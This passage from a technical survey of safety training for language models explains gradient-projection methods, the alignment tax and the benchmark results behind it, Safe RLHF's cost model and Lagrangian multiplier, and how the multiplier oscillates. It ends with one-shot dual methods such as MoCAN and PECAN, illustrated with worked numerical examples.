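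If the eigenvalues were exactly zero, this protection would last for any number of steps, because each layer's outputs on the sampled text would stay the same, and so would the next layer's inputs. In practice, the cut-off allows small changes, and text unlike the 1,000 samples may use directions that the method treats as free. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each weight's update after the projection, can push the update back into protected directions.

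Niu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using a safety classifier as the reward, no KL penalty and 11,000 prompts from the Peking University data. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Qwen's rate of harmful answers fell from 13.8% to 0.5%. Its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 74.8% before training and 75.1% after, and its scores for general knowledge, code and instruction following barely changed. Llama's largest loss was in its AlpacaEval win rate, which fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. Sampling more general text protected abilities better but made the model less safe, because it left fewer directions free.

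Two other methods project gradients against each other instead of against the layer's inputs. OGPSA, from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, computes the gradients of the loss on small sets of general data, turns them into perpendicular unit vectors U, and removes their components from the safety gradient g:

g′ = g − U(Uᵀg).

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes a safety step only when the step would make reasoning worse. If the reasoning gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−3, 4), SAVeR² and OGPSA both change the safety gradient to (0, 4). If the safety gradient is (3, 4), the step also helps reasoning, so SAVeR² leaves it unchanged, while OGPSA still reduces it to (0, 4).

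Both rules protect abilities only to first order, meaning for small steps from the current weights, and the protected directions go out of date as the weights change. In one OGPSA experiment, Qwen2.5-7B started with a score of 3.33% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. After training, it scored 3.35% when the method recomputed the directions every five steps and 1.50% when it never recomputed them. SAVeR² gives an upper bound on the total drop in reasoning ability, but the bound grows with every step and depends on how sharply the loss surface curves, which is hard to know for a large network.

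Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts weight changes more simply. It freezes W and adds a trained product of two thin matrices. This limits how many independent directions the change can have, but not which directions they are. The results below show that this gives weak protection.

Restrictions on hidden states, the vectors that a network computes while it processes text, have a similar gap. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model so that two directions in its hidden states, one associated with recognising harm and one with refusing, become active together on harmful prompts. Their method cut the average success rate of jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B by a factor of 4.67 while roughly preserving helpfulness. The safety loss covers only those two directions, but the resulting weight changes can alter others. Chua and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty on harmless prompts and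 give it the largest weight of any term in the loss.

### What happens to general abilities

Testing abilities directly avoids guessing which directions matter. Researchers call a loss of ability after safety training the alignment tax or safety tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues measured it after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, using 10,000 examples from the Peking University data. StrongREJECT measures safety on harmful requests, MMLU tests academic knowledge and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Higher scores are better on all three.

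| | StrongREJECT | MMLU | IFEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** | 56.6 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 1.9 |
| Safety training | 99.9 | 69.0 | 43.3 | 0.3 |
| Safety training with LoRA | 99.9 | 61.2 | 16.8 | 0.1 |
| Safety training with OGPSA | 94.5 | 70.0 | 57.7 | 3.3 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | 44.8 | 73.5 | 64.3 | 3.3 |
| Safety training | 95.5 | 72.1 | 51.9 | 0.5 |
| Safety training with LoRA | 100.0 | 64.8 | 29.4 | 0.0 |
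| Safety training with OGPSA | 97.1 | 70.6 | 64.0 | 3.0 |

Ordinary safety training lowered Llama's MMLU score by about two points and its instruction-following score by 24, so a developer who checked only MMLU would miss the larger drop. OGPSA recovered more than half of the loss in instruction following but lowered safety by about five points. LoRA did worst on every general test here, although it lost less than full training when Llama was trained with DPO alone.

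For reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, the main concern is mathematics and code. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model. On the 7-billion-parameter version, earlier safety methods lowered the average over five general tests from 65.5 to between 60.0 and 63.5, while SAVeR² lowered it only to 64.8. But with SAVeR², the score on one of those tests, a set of programming problems called LiveCodeBench, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, which is ten fewer of the 166 problems. Without the gradient projection, the model solved two fewer problems still and scored 2.5 points lower on a mathematics test. The projection therefore seems to help, but it accounts for only a small part of the result and doesn't eliminate the tax, although Sun, Liu and colleagues claim it does.

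The choice of training data may matter more. Safety examples for reasoning models often come from another model, so their style differs from what the trained model would write. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes rewriting the examples to resemble the model's own output, which improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on one safety dataset and 21.2% on another, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Models also tended to lose more reasoning ability when the examples were further from their own distribution, which gives some support to the idea behind the KL penalty.

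Safety and general ability can improve in the same stage of training. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models on safety and general tasks together, before instruction tuning, using material the models had generated themselves. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the success rate of attacks fell from 25.4% to 4.9% and the average general score rose from 70.3 to 77.1. The higher score doesn't mean that safety training itself improves reasoning, since much of the material was general and the base models had never learned to follow instructions.

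A method can also preserve abilities by changing very little. In Niu and colleagues' tests, one of the methods from *One-Shot Safety Alignment* kept Qwen's general scores close to where they started, but the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench rose from 13.8% to 17.8%. Safe RLHF reduced accuracy on MATH from 74.8% to 44.6% and more than doubled the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench. Since both ability and safety got worse, Safe RLHF's original settings probably suit these newer models poorly, and the comparison is weak evidence of how well the method could do.

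### When the measures disagree

Niu and colleagues also compared NSPO with GRPO, with and without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, GRPO made the model safe but damaged its general abilities. Adding the penalty largely preserved those abilities but lost much of the safety gain. NSPO kept both the safety gain and the general abilities, yet it appeared to move the model's weights further than either version of GRPO did. It moved the hidden states more on harmful prompts, and about as much on general prompts as GRPO with the penalty did.

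This is possible because a weight matrix can change a great deal in its null space, the directions that general text doesn't use, without affecting the outputs on that text. Distance in weights is therefore a poor guide to behaviour. Small changes in weights can also alter behaviour a lot, as when six small training steps undid the Llama chat model's safety. The evidence on distance is fairly weak here, because Niu and colleagues judged it from t-SNE plots, which reduce many dimensions to two and don't reliably preserve distances.

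The KL penalty did poorly in this comparison because the training prompts were the harmful ones, where a large change was the goal. A single divergence combines wanted and unwanted change, so it helps to compute it separately for each kind of prompt. For SAVeR², Sun, Liu and colleagues found a high divergence throughout the answers to safety prompts and a very low one on general prompts. A low divergence on general prompts still doesn't establish that the model kept its abilities, since a small change in probabilities at one step of a calculation can make the final answer wrong. Each ability has to be tested directly.

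Hidden states can reveal things that the answer does not. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer lets a simple classifier recognise the harm from the hidden states, even though the model is still complying. But hidden states do not always predict what a model will do. *RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 variants of Llama, Gemma and Qwen by how closely their hidden states on harmful prompts matched the refusal direction of the official model. The score correlated strongly with measured safety, at 0.93, and ranked 83% of pairs correctly. However, one Gemma variant used to calibrate the score matched the refusal direction less closely than the official model did, yet gave harmful answers less often (7.6% of the time against 23.0%). Huang, Chen and colleagues therefore recommend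 using the score to decide which models to test first, and still testing actual answers to find out how safe the models are.

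## Harm as a cost with a limit, and the multiplier that enforces it

Unlike a limit on departure from the reference model, a harm constraint needs a score for the harm in each answer, a limit on that score and a training procedure that enforces the limit. Safe RLHF was the first method to combine all three for language models. Dai and colleagues borrowed the procedure from safe reinforcement learning, a field that mostly trains simulated robots to do a task while keeping accidents rare.

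### Labelling harm and helpfulness separately

Annotators followed the *BeaverTails* method. They labeled the answers for safety based on the 14 harm categories, then ranked them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each prompt had three to six answers, which gave 3 to 15 pairs.

Separating the questions made annotators more consistent, but they still agreed less than 70% of the time, which is modest because two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Dai and colleagues also checked a sample of each batch against their own judgement. They approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall preferences. The first figure is partly a result of their rejecting any batch that scored below 90%.

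A data company recruited the annotators and kept 70 of about 200 candidates. All 70 had matched the researchers' answer key at least 90% of the time, so the labels reflect one team's view of harm, applied fairly consistently.

### A cost model with a meaningful zero

To give the cost model c the fixed zero that a limit needs, Dai and colleagues trained it on rankings and safety labels together, with the loss

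L(c) = −E[ln σ(c(x, yₕ) − c(x, yₗ))] − E[ln σ(sₕ · c(x, yₕ)) + ln σ(sₗ · c(x, yₗ))].

Here yₕ is the answer that annotators ranked as more harmful and yₗ the less harmful one. The sign s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe.

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second part has the same form if one imagines a borderline answer y₀, exactly between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Labelling an answer harmful then means ranking it as more harmful than y₀, which has probability σ(c(x, y) − 0), and labelling it safe means the opposite ranking. Nobody has to write y₀, because only its cost enters the formula. In the three-answer example, full harmful help has a cost of +3 and a 95% chance of being labelled harmful, safe partial help has a cost of −1 and a 27% chance, and a refusal has a cost of −3 and a 5% chance.

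The safety labels are essential. When Dai and colleagues trained on rankings alone, the sign of the score matched the safety label only 55.4% of the time. Moving the threshold would not have helped much, because the scores of safe and unsafe answers overlapped almost completely. The labels also seem to improve the ranking, which was 69.5% accurate without them and 74.47% with them.

The table below gives the models' accuracy on held-out data over three rounds of data collection. The last row gives the share of paired answers that annotators labelled safe, calculated from the published counts of answer pairs.

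| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% |
| Cost model, ranking | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |
| Answers labelled safe | 49% | 70% | 89% |

Telling safe answers from unsafe ones probably became harder after the first round because the researchers added prompts designed to trick the latest model. If the test data had the same mix of safe and unsafe answers as the labelled pairs, calling every answer safe would have been right slightly more often than the 85.88% achieved in round 3.

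### Whether a plain safety classifier would do

A simpler design would drop the rankings and use an ordinary safety classifier as the cost. Dai and colleagues tried this, using the classifier's raw output before its conversion to a probability, and found that training improved harmlessness much less. They attribute this to the missing rankings, which show which of two answers is safer, whereas the labels only locate the limit. Training a classifier does little to separate two answers that are both clearly harmful, so its output gives a model that produces only such answers little guidance on how to improve.

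*Certifiable Safe RLHF* takes the opposite view. When annotators rank two safe answers, the ranking loss raises the cost of the slightly worse one, and the paper argues that this can push the cost above zero, which marks the answer as unsafe. A prompt with k answers has k(k − 1)/2 pairwise rankings but only k safety labels, so the rankings should outweigh the labels as k grows.

This count does not match Dai and colleagues' loss, which includes two label terms for every ranking. Suppose the worse of two safe answers has a cost of zero and the better one has a negative cost. The ranking term then pushes the worse answer's cost up with a strength of less than ½, while that answer's label term pushes the cost down with a strength of exactly ½. If the cost model could fit each answer's score freely, the rankings could never raise a safe answer's cost above zero.

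But real cost models make such mistakes, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives examples. In one, a novelist asks how a character might pick a lock, and the language model answers that this is unrealistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this harmless reply 0.80, which counts as unsafe. It also scored a refusal as unsafe, apparently because it contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical". A network that reacts to keywords can make these errors whether it learned from rankings or from labels.

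The paper's alternative is a classifier built on Llama-2-7B-chat, which matched human safety judgements about 92% of the time. People preferred the resulting language model in about 60% of comparisons with earlier methods, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the new method also used different training data and a different way of enforcing the limit, so this result doesn't show whether rankings help.

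### From every answer to the average

Dai and colleagues started from a strict version of the problem:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y.

Reinforcement learning estimates averages from samples, so it has no straightforward way to guarantee that every possible answer stays within a cost limit. A language model also gives almost any string of tokens some tiny probability, so it could never meet such a strict constraint exactly. The constraint therefore applies only to the average cost, E[c(x, y)], which must stay at or below a threshold t.

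Limiting the average cost is a much weaker requirement than limiting the cost of every answer, because very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Lowering the limit, t, partly compensates for this. Dai and colleagues set t to 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. At −3, the average cost could be no higher than that of an answer with a 95% chance of being labeled safe.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to combine both parts into one expression, the Lagrangian:

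L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y)] − λ · (E[c(x, y)] − t), with λ ≥ 0.

The model π is chosen to maximize this expression, and the multiplier λ to minimize it. If the average cost exceeds the limit, a large enough λ makes the expression arbitrarily negative, so no amount of reward can offset the violation. If the average cost is below the limit, λ = 0 minimizes the expression, leaving only the reward. The solution is a pair (π, λ) where changing π alone cannot raise the expression and changing λ alone cannot lower it. At this solution, either the limit has no effect and λ is zero, or the average cost equals the limit t.

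The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price for violating the constraint. Training finds the value of λ after the developer chooses the limit. At λ = 2, an answer needs two more points of reward to make up for each extra point of cost.

### One training step

Training repeats the following steps.

1. The language model writes two answers to each prompt in a batch, with settings that encourage variety.
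2. The reward model and the cost model each score every complete answer. The training program also computes the KL penalty for each token, with β = 0.1.
3. PPO updates the language model to make answers with a high combined score more likely. The combined score is (r − λc)/(1 + λ).
4. The program estimates the average cost from recent answers and updates the multiplier by the rule ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (E[c] − t), where α is a step size.

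Suppose α = 0.04, the limit is −3 and λ is 1. An average cost of −1 exceeds the limit by 2, so ln λ rises by 0.08 and λ becomes 1.08. If the average cost is −4 instead, λ falls to 0.96. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive and makes it change faster when it is large. At λ = 4, the same excess of 2 raises λ to 5.5 in one step.

Dividing the score by 1 + λ stops the updates from growing as λ rises. At λ = 1, reward and cost have equal weight, and at λ = 9 the cost has 90% of the weight. The division explains why Dai and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the reward and add it to the cost, since the penalty then keeps the weight β after the division. But relative to the undivided score r − λc, the penalty per nat of divergence is β(1 + λ). With β = 0.1 and λ = 4, that is 0.5 instead of 0.1. A strict harm limit therefore also keeps the model closer to its reference model, which would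 not happen in the usual formulation with a fixed β.

The training loss has one more term, which rewards the model for continuing to reproduce Alpaca's original demonstrations. Its weight was 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues ran the whole process three times, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round they collected answers from the latest model, had annotators label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. Researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers before the second and third rounds, and added the prompts that succeeded to the data, 464 before the second round and 636 before the third.

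Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. People and GPT-4 also rated Beaver-v3 more helpful. In the first round, the adjustable multiplier did better than the fixed cost weights that Dai and colleagues tried.

One attack prompt asked for the ideal murder weapon. Beaver-v1 refused, but explained its refusal by describing which weapons would work well. Beaver-v3 refused without giving such details, although its stated reason, that possessing a weapon used in a crime is illegal, made little sense.

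The fall to 2.45% came from the whole process, not just the multiplier. Each round also brought new labels and new prompts. The researchers then compared checkpoints from each training run, using human ratings on a small test set and a separate pair of scoring models, and kept one that was well trained but not yet over-optimised. The released models are therefore selected checkpoints, not necessarily the final ones. The researchers chose checkpoints for the competing methods in the same way, so this selection doesn't make the comparison unfair.

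In the second and third rounds, the KL penalty used the previous round's model as its reference, so nothing limited the total distance from Alpaca-7B.

The result is now dated, and there is little evidence on newer models. When Niu and colleagues applied Safe RLHF with its original settings to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, harmful answers became more common. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* includes a more recent test of a multiplier method on the Peking University data, but the language model had only 70 million parameters and the test aimed to check that training converged. The paper's convergence proof also assumes that the objective is curved in the multiplier λ, whereas a Lagrangian is linear in λ.

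Cost may be one reason few groups have repeated the full process. Dai and colleagues put it at about $70,000 for annotation and $120,000 for equipment, although one training run took only 10 to 20 hours.

### Why the multiplier can oscillate

The multiplier λ responds to violations only after they happen, and it keeps rising while the average cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit. The high λ then pushes the cost well below the limit, which makes the model needlessly cautious, and λ starts to fall. It is at its lowest when the cost returns to the limit, so the cost overshoots again.

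*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports this pattern in simulated robots, with the multiplier lagging a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. In control engineering terms, the standard update is an integral controller, which acts on the sum of all past errors and tends to oscillate when poorly tuned.

A slower multiplier avoids some of the swings, and many convergence proofs require λ to change more slowly than the model. But the model may then violate the limit for a long time before the penalty takes full effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a multiplier that reacts too strongly makes the model over-cautious.

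Oscillation can arise even without noise or delay. Suppose one player adjusts a to make the product a · b large, while another adjusts b to make it small. The solution is a = b = 0. Both players update at once, so at each step a rises by half of b, and b falls by half of a. Starting from (1, 0), the pair moves to (1, −0.5), (0.75, −1) and (0.25, −1.375). It circles the solution and gets 12% farther from it with each step. If the players instead take turns, so that b responds to the new value of a, the pair circles forever without moving away or settling.

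However, the average position over a full circle is close to the solution, and the classical guarantees for such methods apply to this average. These guarantees are of little help in practice because a developer deploys one model, usually the last, and averaging the weights of many large networks does not average their behaviour.

In Safe RLHF, the KL penalty damps the circling by pulling the model back towards the reference model. This damping weakens as β gets smaller.

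### Making the last model converge

Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the multiplier. One is proportional to the current violation, so λ starts to fall as soon as the violation shrinks rather than after it ends. The other depends on how fast the cost is changing, so λ responds to where the cost is heading. In the robot simulations, these terms largely removed the oscillation and made the results less sensitive to settings.

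Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, apply a related idea to language models and prove that it works under stated conditions. Their method keeps a current model and multiplier, and makes a prediction of each before it changes them:

1. predict the next model, using the last predicted multiplier;
2. predict the next multiplier, using the average safety of the last predicted model;
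3. update the current model, using the predicted multiplier;
4. update the current multiplier, using the average safety of the predicted model.

The updates to the model and the multiplier thus each use a prediction of the other's next value instead of its previous value. In the theorem, the distance to the solution is the KL divergence between the best model and the current one, plus the squared error in the multiplier. An upper bound on this distance shrinks by a constant factor at every step, so the last model itself converges.

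The proof makes several assumptions.

- Some model must satisfy the limit with room to spare. This is known as Slater's condition, and it ensures that a finite multiplier is enough. If a safe model beats the limit by 0.5 and scores two points below the best allowed model on the objective, the right λ is at most 2/0.5 = 4.
- All reward and safety scores must lie within a fixed range.
- The reference model must give every possible answer at least some minimum probability.
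- Training must be able to reach any set of answer probabilities, with exact averages and suitable step sizes.

The last assumption fails for a neural network, because its weights cannot represent every set of probabilities and its updates rely on samples. For this case, Li and colleagues prove only that the final model ends up within some distance of the best one the network can represent. That distance depends on the errors in each update and on the minimum probability of an answer, which is extremely small for answers of several hundred tokens. The guarantee could therefore be very loose in practice.

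Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem that has only two answers, P and Q. P has a reward of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, while Q has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 0.3. The average safety score must be at least zero, so a model can give P at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives P exactly that often, so it is the best allowed model. The right multiplier is 1, since both answers then have a combined score of 0.3.

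A β of 0.05 restrains the model very little. If λ were fixed at 0.9, the best model would give P 76% of the time, and at 1.1 only 5%. With a step size of 0.6 for λ, the standard updates kept oscillating, while the optimistic ones converged. This result depends heavily on the step size. When the model and λ update at the same time, the standard method spirals inwards near the solution for any step size below about 0.24. When they take turns, it still spirals inwards at 0.6, but slowly.

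The test on Alpaca-7B has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. Their learning rate for the language model was about five times that of Dai and colleagues, and their step size for λ was 12 to 50 times as large. Under these settings, the optimistic method met the safety constraint and scored higher on reward and safety, as measured by the same Beaver models that guided training. This is good evidence that the method tolerates poor settings, but it doesn't show that a carefully tuned Safe RLHF run would benefit from it.

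The version they tested on Alpaca-7B is also simpler than the one in the proof. It leaves PPO unchanged and only replaces the latest violation gₜ in the multiplier's update with 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁. If the average cost was 3 points above the limit at the last step and is 2 points above it now, the multiplier changes as if the cost were 1 point above. Over a training run, these updates add up to the sum of all violations so far, with the latest counted twice. The extra count is essentially the proportional term of Stooke and colleagues, applied to the logarithm of λ.

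Other methods avoid the circling by changing how updates to the model and to λ alternate. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) describes training the model close to its optimum for each value of λ before changing λ. Each update to λ then reflects the behavior of a model that has adapted to the current value, but every change requires another long training run, and the guarantee again has a gap that depends on what the network can represent.

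*Certifiable Safe RLHF* removes the adjustable multiplier. It subtracts a fixed multiple of the violation when the average cost is above the limit and nothing when it is below. This prevents the oscillation that can occur when the model and multiplier adjust to each other. A large enough multiple keeps the violation as small as the developer wants. The required multiple depends on the range of the rewards and grows without bound as the permitted violation shrinks. The experiments use a moderate fixed value instead of the one in the theorem.

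*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) does without fitted reward and cost models. During training, people compare whole conversations for helpfulness and harmlessness and judge whether single conversations are harmful. Liu, Kline and Wei treat that judgement as a comparison with an imagined borderline case, as Dai and colleagues do, and prove how fast the method approaches the best allowed model. The proof assumes Slater's condition. It also assumes a separate adjustable number for every action in every situation, which is feasible for a small game but not for a language model.

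### An absolute limit or a required improvement

Safe RLHF sets an absolute limit on average cost. Huang and colleagues instead require the trained model to improve on the reference model by a margin b:

E over π₀ [c] − E over π [c] ≥ b.

The two forms are equivalent when b equals the reference model's average cost minus t. In the three-answer example, the reference model's average cost is 0.40, so a limit of zero is the same as requiring an improvement of 0.40.

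Errors in the cost model affect an absolute limit but can leave a required improvement unchanged. If the model scores every answer to a medical question two points too high, and a quarter of the prompts are medical, the measured average is half a point too high, and an absolute limit of 0 becomes a real limit of −0.5. The required improvement stays the same because the error raises both averages equally. A cost model trained on rankings alone can have a different error of this kind for every prompt, so an absolute limit on its scores would be meaningless. Huang and colleagues can therefore use preference data without safety labels, while Safe RLHF cannot.

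The disadvantage of a margin is that it does not specify how safe the result must be. A 3-point improvement takes a model with an average cost of +5 only to +2, where most of its answers may still be harmful. The same margin requires a model that starts at −6 to reach −9, which may be impossible or make it refuse harmless requests. The margin also adds up in repeated training like that of Dai and colleagues, where each round starts from the previous model, so three rounds would require a 9-point improvement.

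A margin that suits Alpaca-7B is therefore unlikely to suit a newer model that already refuses most harmful requests. An absolute limit transfers more easily, provided that zero still separates safe from unsafe answers in the newer model's output. Dai and colleagues collected new labels and retrained the cost model in every round, but a developer who reuses the published Beaver cost model on a different language model skips that step.

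## Computing the multiplier before training or at generation

Safe RLHF adjusts the multiplier λ throughout training. Because of the KL penalty, a developer can instead compute λ in advance from answers the reference model has already written. For any λ, the best model is the exponentially tilted reference model, with r − λc in place of the reward. The developer can therefore find its average cost without training the model, by weighting each of the reference model's answers by exp((r − λc)/β) and taking the weighted average of their costs.

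### The dual function

With the KL penalty included, the Lagrangian for a limit t on average cost is

E[r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + λt.

Apart from λt, this is the standard RLHF objective with r − λc as the reward. Its maximum over all models is therefore β times the average of ln Z(x), as for the tilted optimum. Writing Z(x) out gives the dual function:

D(λ) = β · Eₓ[ln E over π₀ [exp((r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)) / β)]] + λt.

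For any model that satisfies the limit, the Lagrangian is at least as large as the model's reward minus its KL penalty. D(λ) is at least as large as the Lagrangian, so it is an upper bound on the reward minus KL penalty that any such model can achieve. The lowest value of D gives the tightest bound. If some model satisfies the limit with some margin, the best allowed model reaches that bound.

The lowest value of D is easy to find because D is convex. For any one model, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ with slope t − E[c]. D(λ) is the height of the highest of these lines at λ, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upwards. A search therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the lowest value.

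The slope of D at a given λ is t minus the average cost of the best model for that λ. The curvature of D is the variance of the cost within each prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. Since a variance is never negative, raising λ never raises the average cost. D is smallest where the average cost equals the limit t, or at λ = 0 if the model already meets the limit there.

The penalty also makes the average cost change smoothly with λ. Without it, the best model would give only the top-scoring answer to each prompt. In the three-answer example, that answer would switch from A to C at λ = 0.25, and the average cost would jump from 3 to −1 without passing through 0.

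### Solving the three-answer example

With β = 1 and an average cost limit of 0, the dual function for the example is

D(λ) = ln(0.5 · e^(2 − 3λ) + 0.3 · e^(3λ) + 0.2 · e^(1 + λ)).

Its minimum is near λ = 0.377. The table compares the best model there with those for a smaller and a larger multiplier.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.377 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual function | 1.51 | 1.07 | 2.04 |
| A, full harmful help | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
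| B, refusal | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| C, safe partial help | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Average reward | 1.75 | 1.09 | 0.24 |
| Average cost | 2.12 | 0.00 | −2.47 |
| KL from reference, in nats | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

At the minimum, the average reward (1.09) minus the KL penalty (0.02) equals the dual value (1.07), so no model that satisfies the limit does better on this objective. Guessing λ = 1 would also satisfy the limit, but the model would then refuse 78% of the time.

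The solution is safer but less helpful than the reference model, which has an average reward of 1.20. This is partly because β = 1 heavily penalizes any large change. With β = 0.1, the right multiplier is about 0.298, and the best model gives A 26% of the time, B 2% and C 72%. Its average reward is 1.24 and its average cost is still 0, but it lies 0.70 nats from the reference model. The right λ depends on both β and the limit, so a developer who changes either must recompute λ.

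### One-shot alignment with reward and cost models

Huang and colleagues based one-shot alignment on this calculation. The method fixes λ first, then trains the language model for that single value. MoCAN, the version for developers who have a reward model and a cost model, works as follows.

1. Sample many answers to each prompt from the reference model, and score each for reward and cost.
2. Average the costs to find the reference model's starting level, then choose the required improvement b.
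3. Minimise the dual function by gradient descent, resetting λ to zero whenever a step would make it negative.
4. Take pairs of answers and label one of each pair as preferred. The first answer wins with probability σ(s₁ − s₂), where s = r − λc is an answer's combined score.
5. Train the reference model on these pairs with DPO.

The labels are random because DPO infers the size of a score difference from how often one answer wins. If the higher-scoring answer always won, DPO would infer an infinitely large difference. In the example with λ = 0.377, C scores 1.38 and A scores 0.87, so C should win about 62% of their comparisons.

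The saved scores can be reused when β or the required improvement changes, so trying another setting requires no new answers until the final training run. That run took about 15 hours on one graphics processor with 48 GB of memory. Huang and colleagues guessed that Safe RLHF would need 40 to 60 hours, but its developers had reported 10 to 20 hours on much more expensive equipment, so the saving is mainly in hardware.

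To test MoCAN, 128 answers were drawn from Alpaca-7B for each of 1,000 prompts and used to compute the multiplier λ for eight required safety improvements. A model was then trained for each λ, and its safety gain was measured on separate test prompts.

| λ | Predicted safety gain | Measured gain, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
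| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the measured interval, one of them at its edge. In the other two, the model became slightly safer than predicted. This is a good match, given that the prediction used only the untrained model's answers. The same Beaver models supplied the scores throughout, so the test checks the calculation rather than the trained models' real safety.

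A model with a large gain can still give harmful information. When asked how to write a phishing email, the model trained with λ = 2 replied that this could not be done legally, but then explained how such emails copy a real company's style and rush the recipient.

### How many answers the calculation needs

The computed λ stabilized with about 600 prompts. The number of answers per prompt mattered more. With fewer than 100, λ was too high, especially for large required improvements. A small sample contains few very safe answers, which limits how much reweighting can lower the average cost, so the calculation yields a larger λ to compensate.

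A small β makes this harder. Huang and colleagues used β = 0.1, which gives an answer about 22,000 times the relative weight of one whose combined score is a point lower. A few of the 128 answers can then determine the result for a prompt.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proves that the error in λ shrinks as the numbers of prompts and answers grow. The constants in its bound are too large for the bound to be useful in practice. In the three-answer example, with λ between 0 and 1, keeping the bound on the error in average cost below one point would take more than 10¹⁷ answers per prompt.

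Errors in the scores are a separate problem, which more sampling can't fix. Let ε be the typical error in the difference between the cost scores of two answers to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues proved that the true safety improvement falls short of the target by at most

(ε/√2) · (1 + √(E over π₀ [(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))²])).

The bound is 1.43ε for the example's solution. It grows as the trained model moves away from the reference model, because a few once-rare answers, which the cost model may score wrongly, can come to make up most of its output.

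### One-shot alignment from preferences alone

PECAN, the other version of one-shot alignment, needs no reward or cost model. It starts from pairs of answers with separate human labels for helpfulness and safety.

1. Train two copies of the reference model with DPO, one on the helpfulness labels (π_h) and one on the safety labels (π_s).
2. Sample answers from the reference model and record each answer's log probability under all three models.
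3. Use β ln(π_h/π₀) as the reward and β ln(π_s/π₀) as the safety score, and minimise the dual function to find λ.
4. Relabel the original pairs according to the sum of the reward and λ times the safety score, as in MoCAN, and train the final model with DPO.

The scores in step 3 are known only up to a constant for each prompt. This constant cancels because the constraint requires an improvement over the reference model.

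If all three training runs use the same β and reach their exact optima, the final model is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · (π_h(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) · (π_s(y | x)/π₀(y | x))^λ.

In the three-answer example, the helpfulness model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.81, 0.07 and 0.12, and the safety model gives them 0.004, 0.914 and 0.082. Combining the two with λ = 0.377 gives 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27, the same solution as before.

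PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN when GPT-4 Turbo compared their answers. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the two DPO models, whose log probabilities matched human preferences less reliably than the Beaver models' scores. Some of PECAN's answers were also garbled. When a user wanted to punch a colleague, one model began, "I don against advise to try and resolve this disagreement without physical violence", then recommended a calm conversation. That model used a β of 0.025, so a weak KL penalty may have contributed.

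PECAN trains three language models, so "one-shot" describes only its final stage. A developer who already has suitable helpfulness and safety models can reuse them, even if they were trained with different values of β, as long as those values are known.

### Why the computed multiplier can miss its target

The dual function, like Li and colleagues' convergence proof, assumes that training can reach any set of answer probabilities. A real network can't reach all of them, especially when training updates only a small set of added weights, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Its average cost may therefore differ from the one predicted for the same λ.

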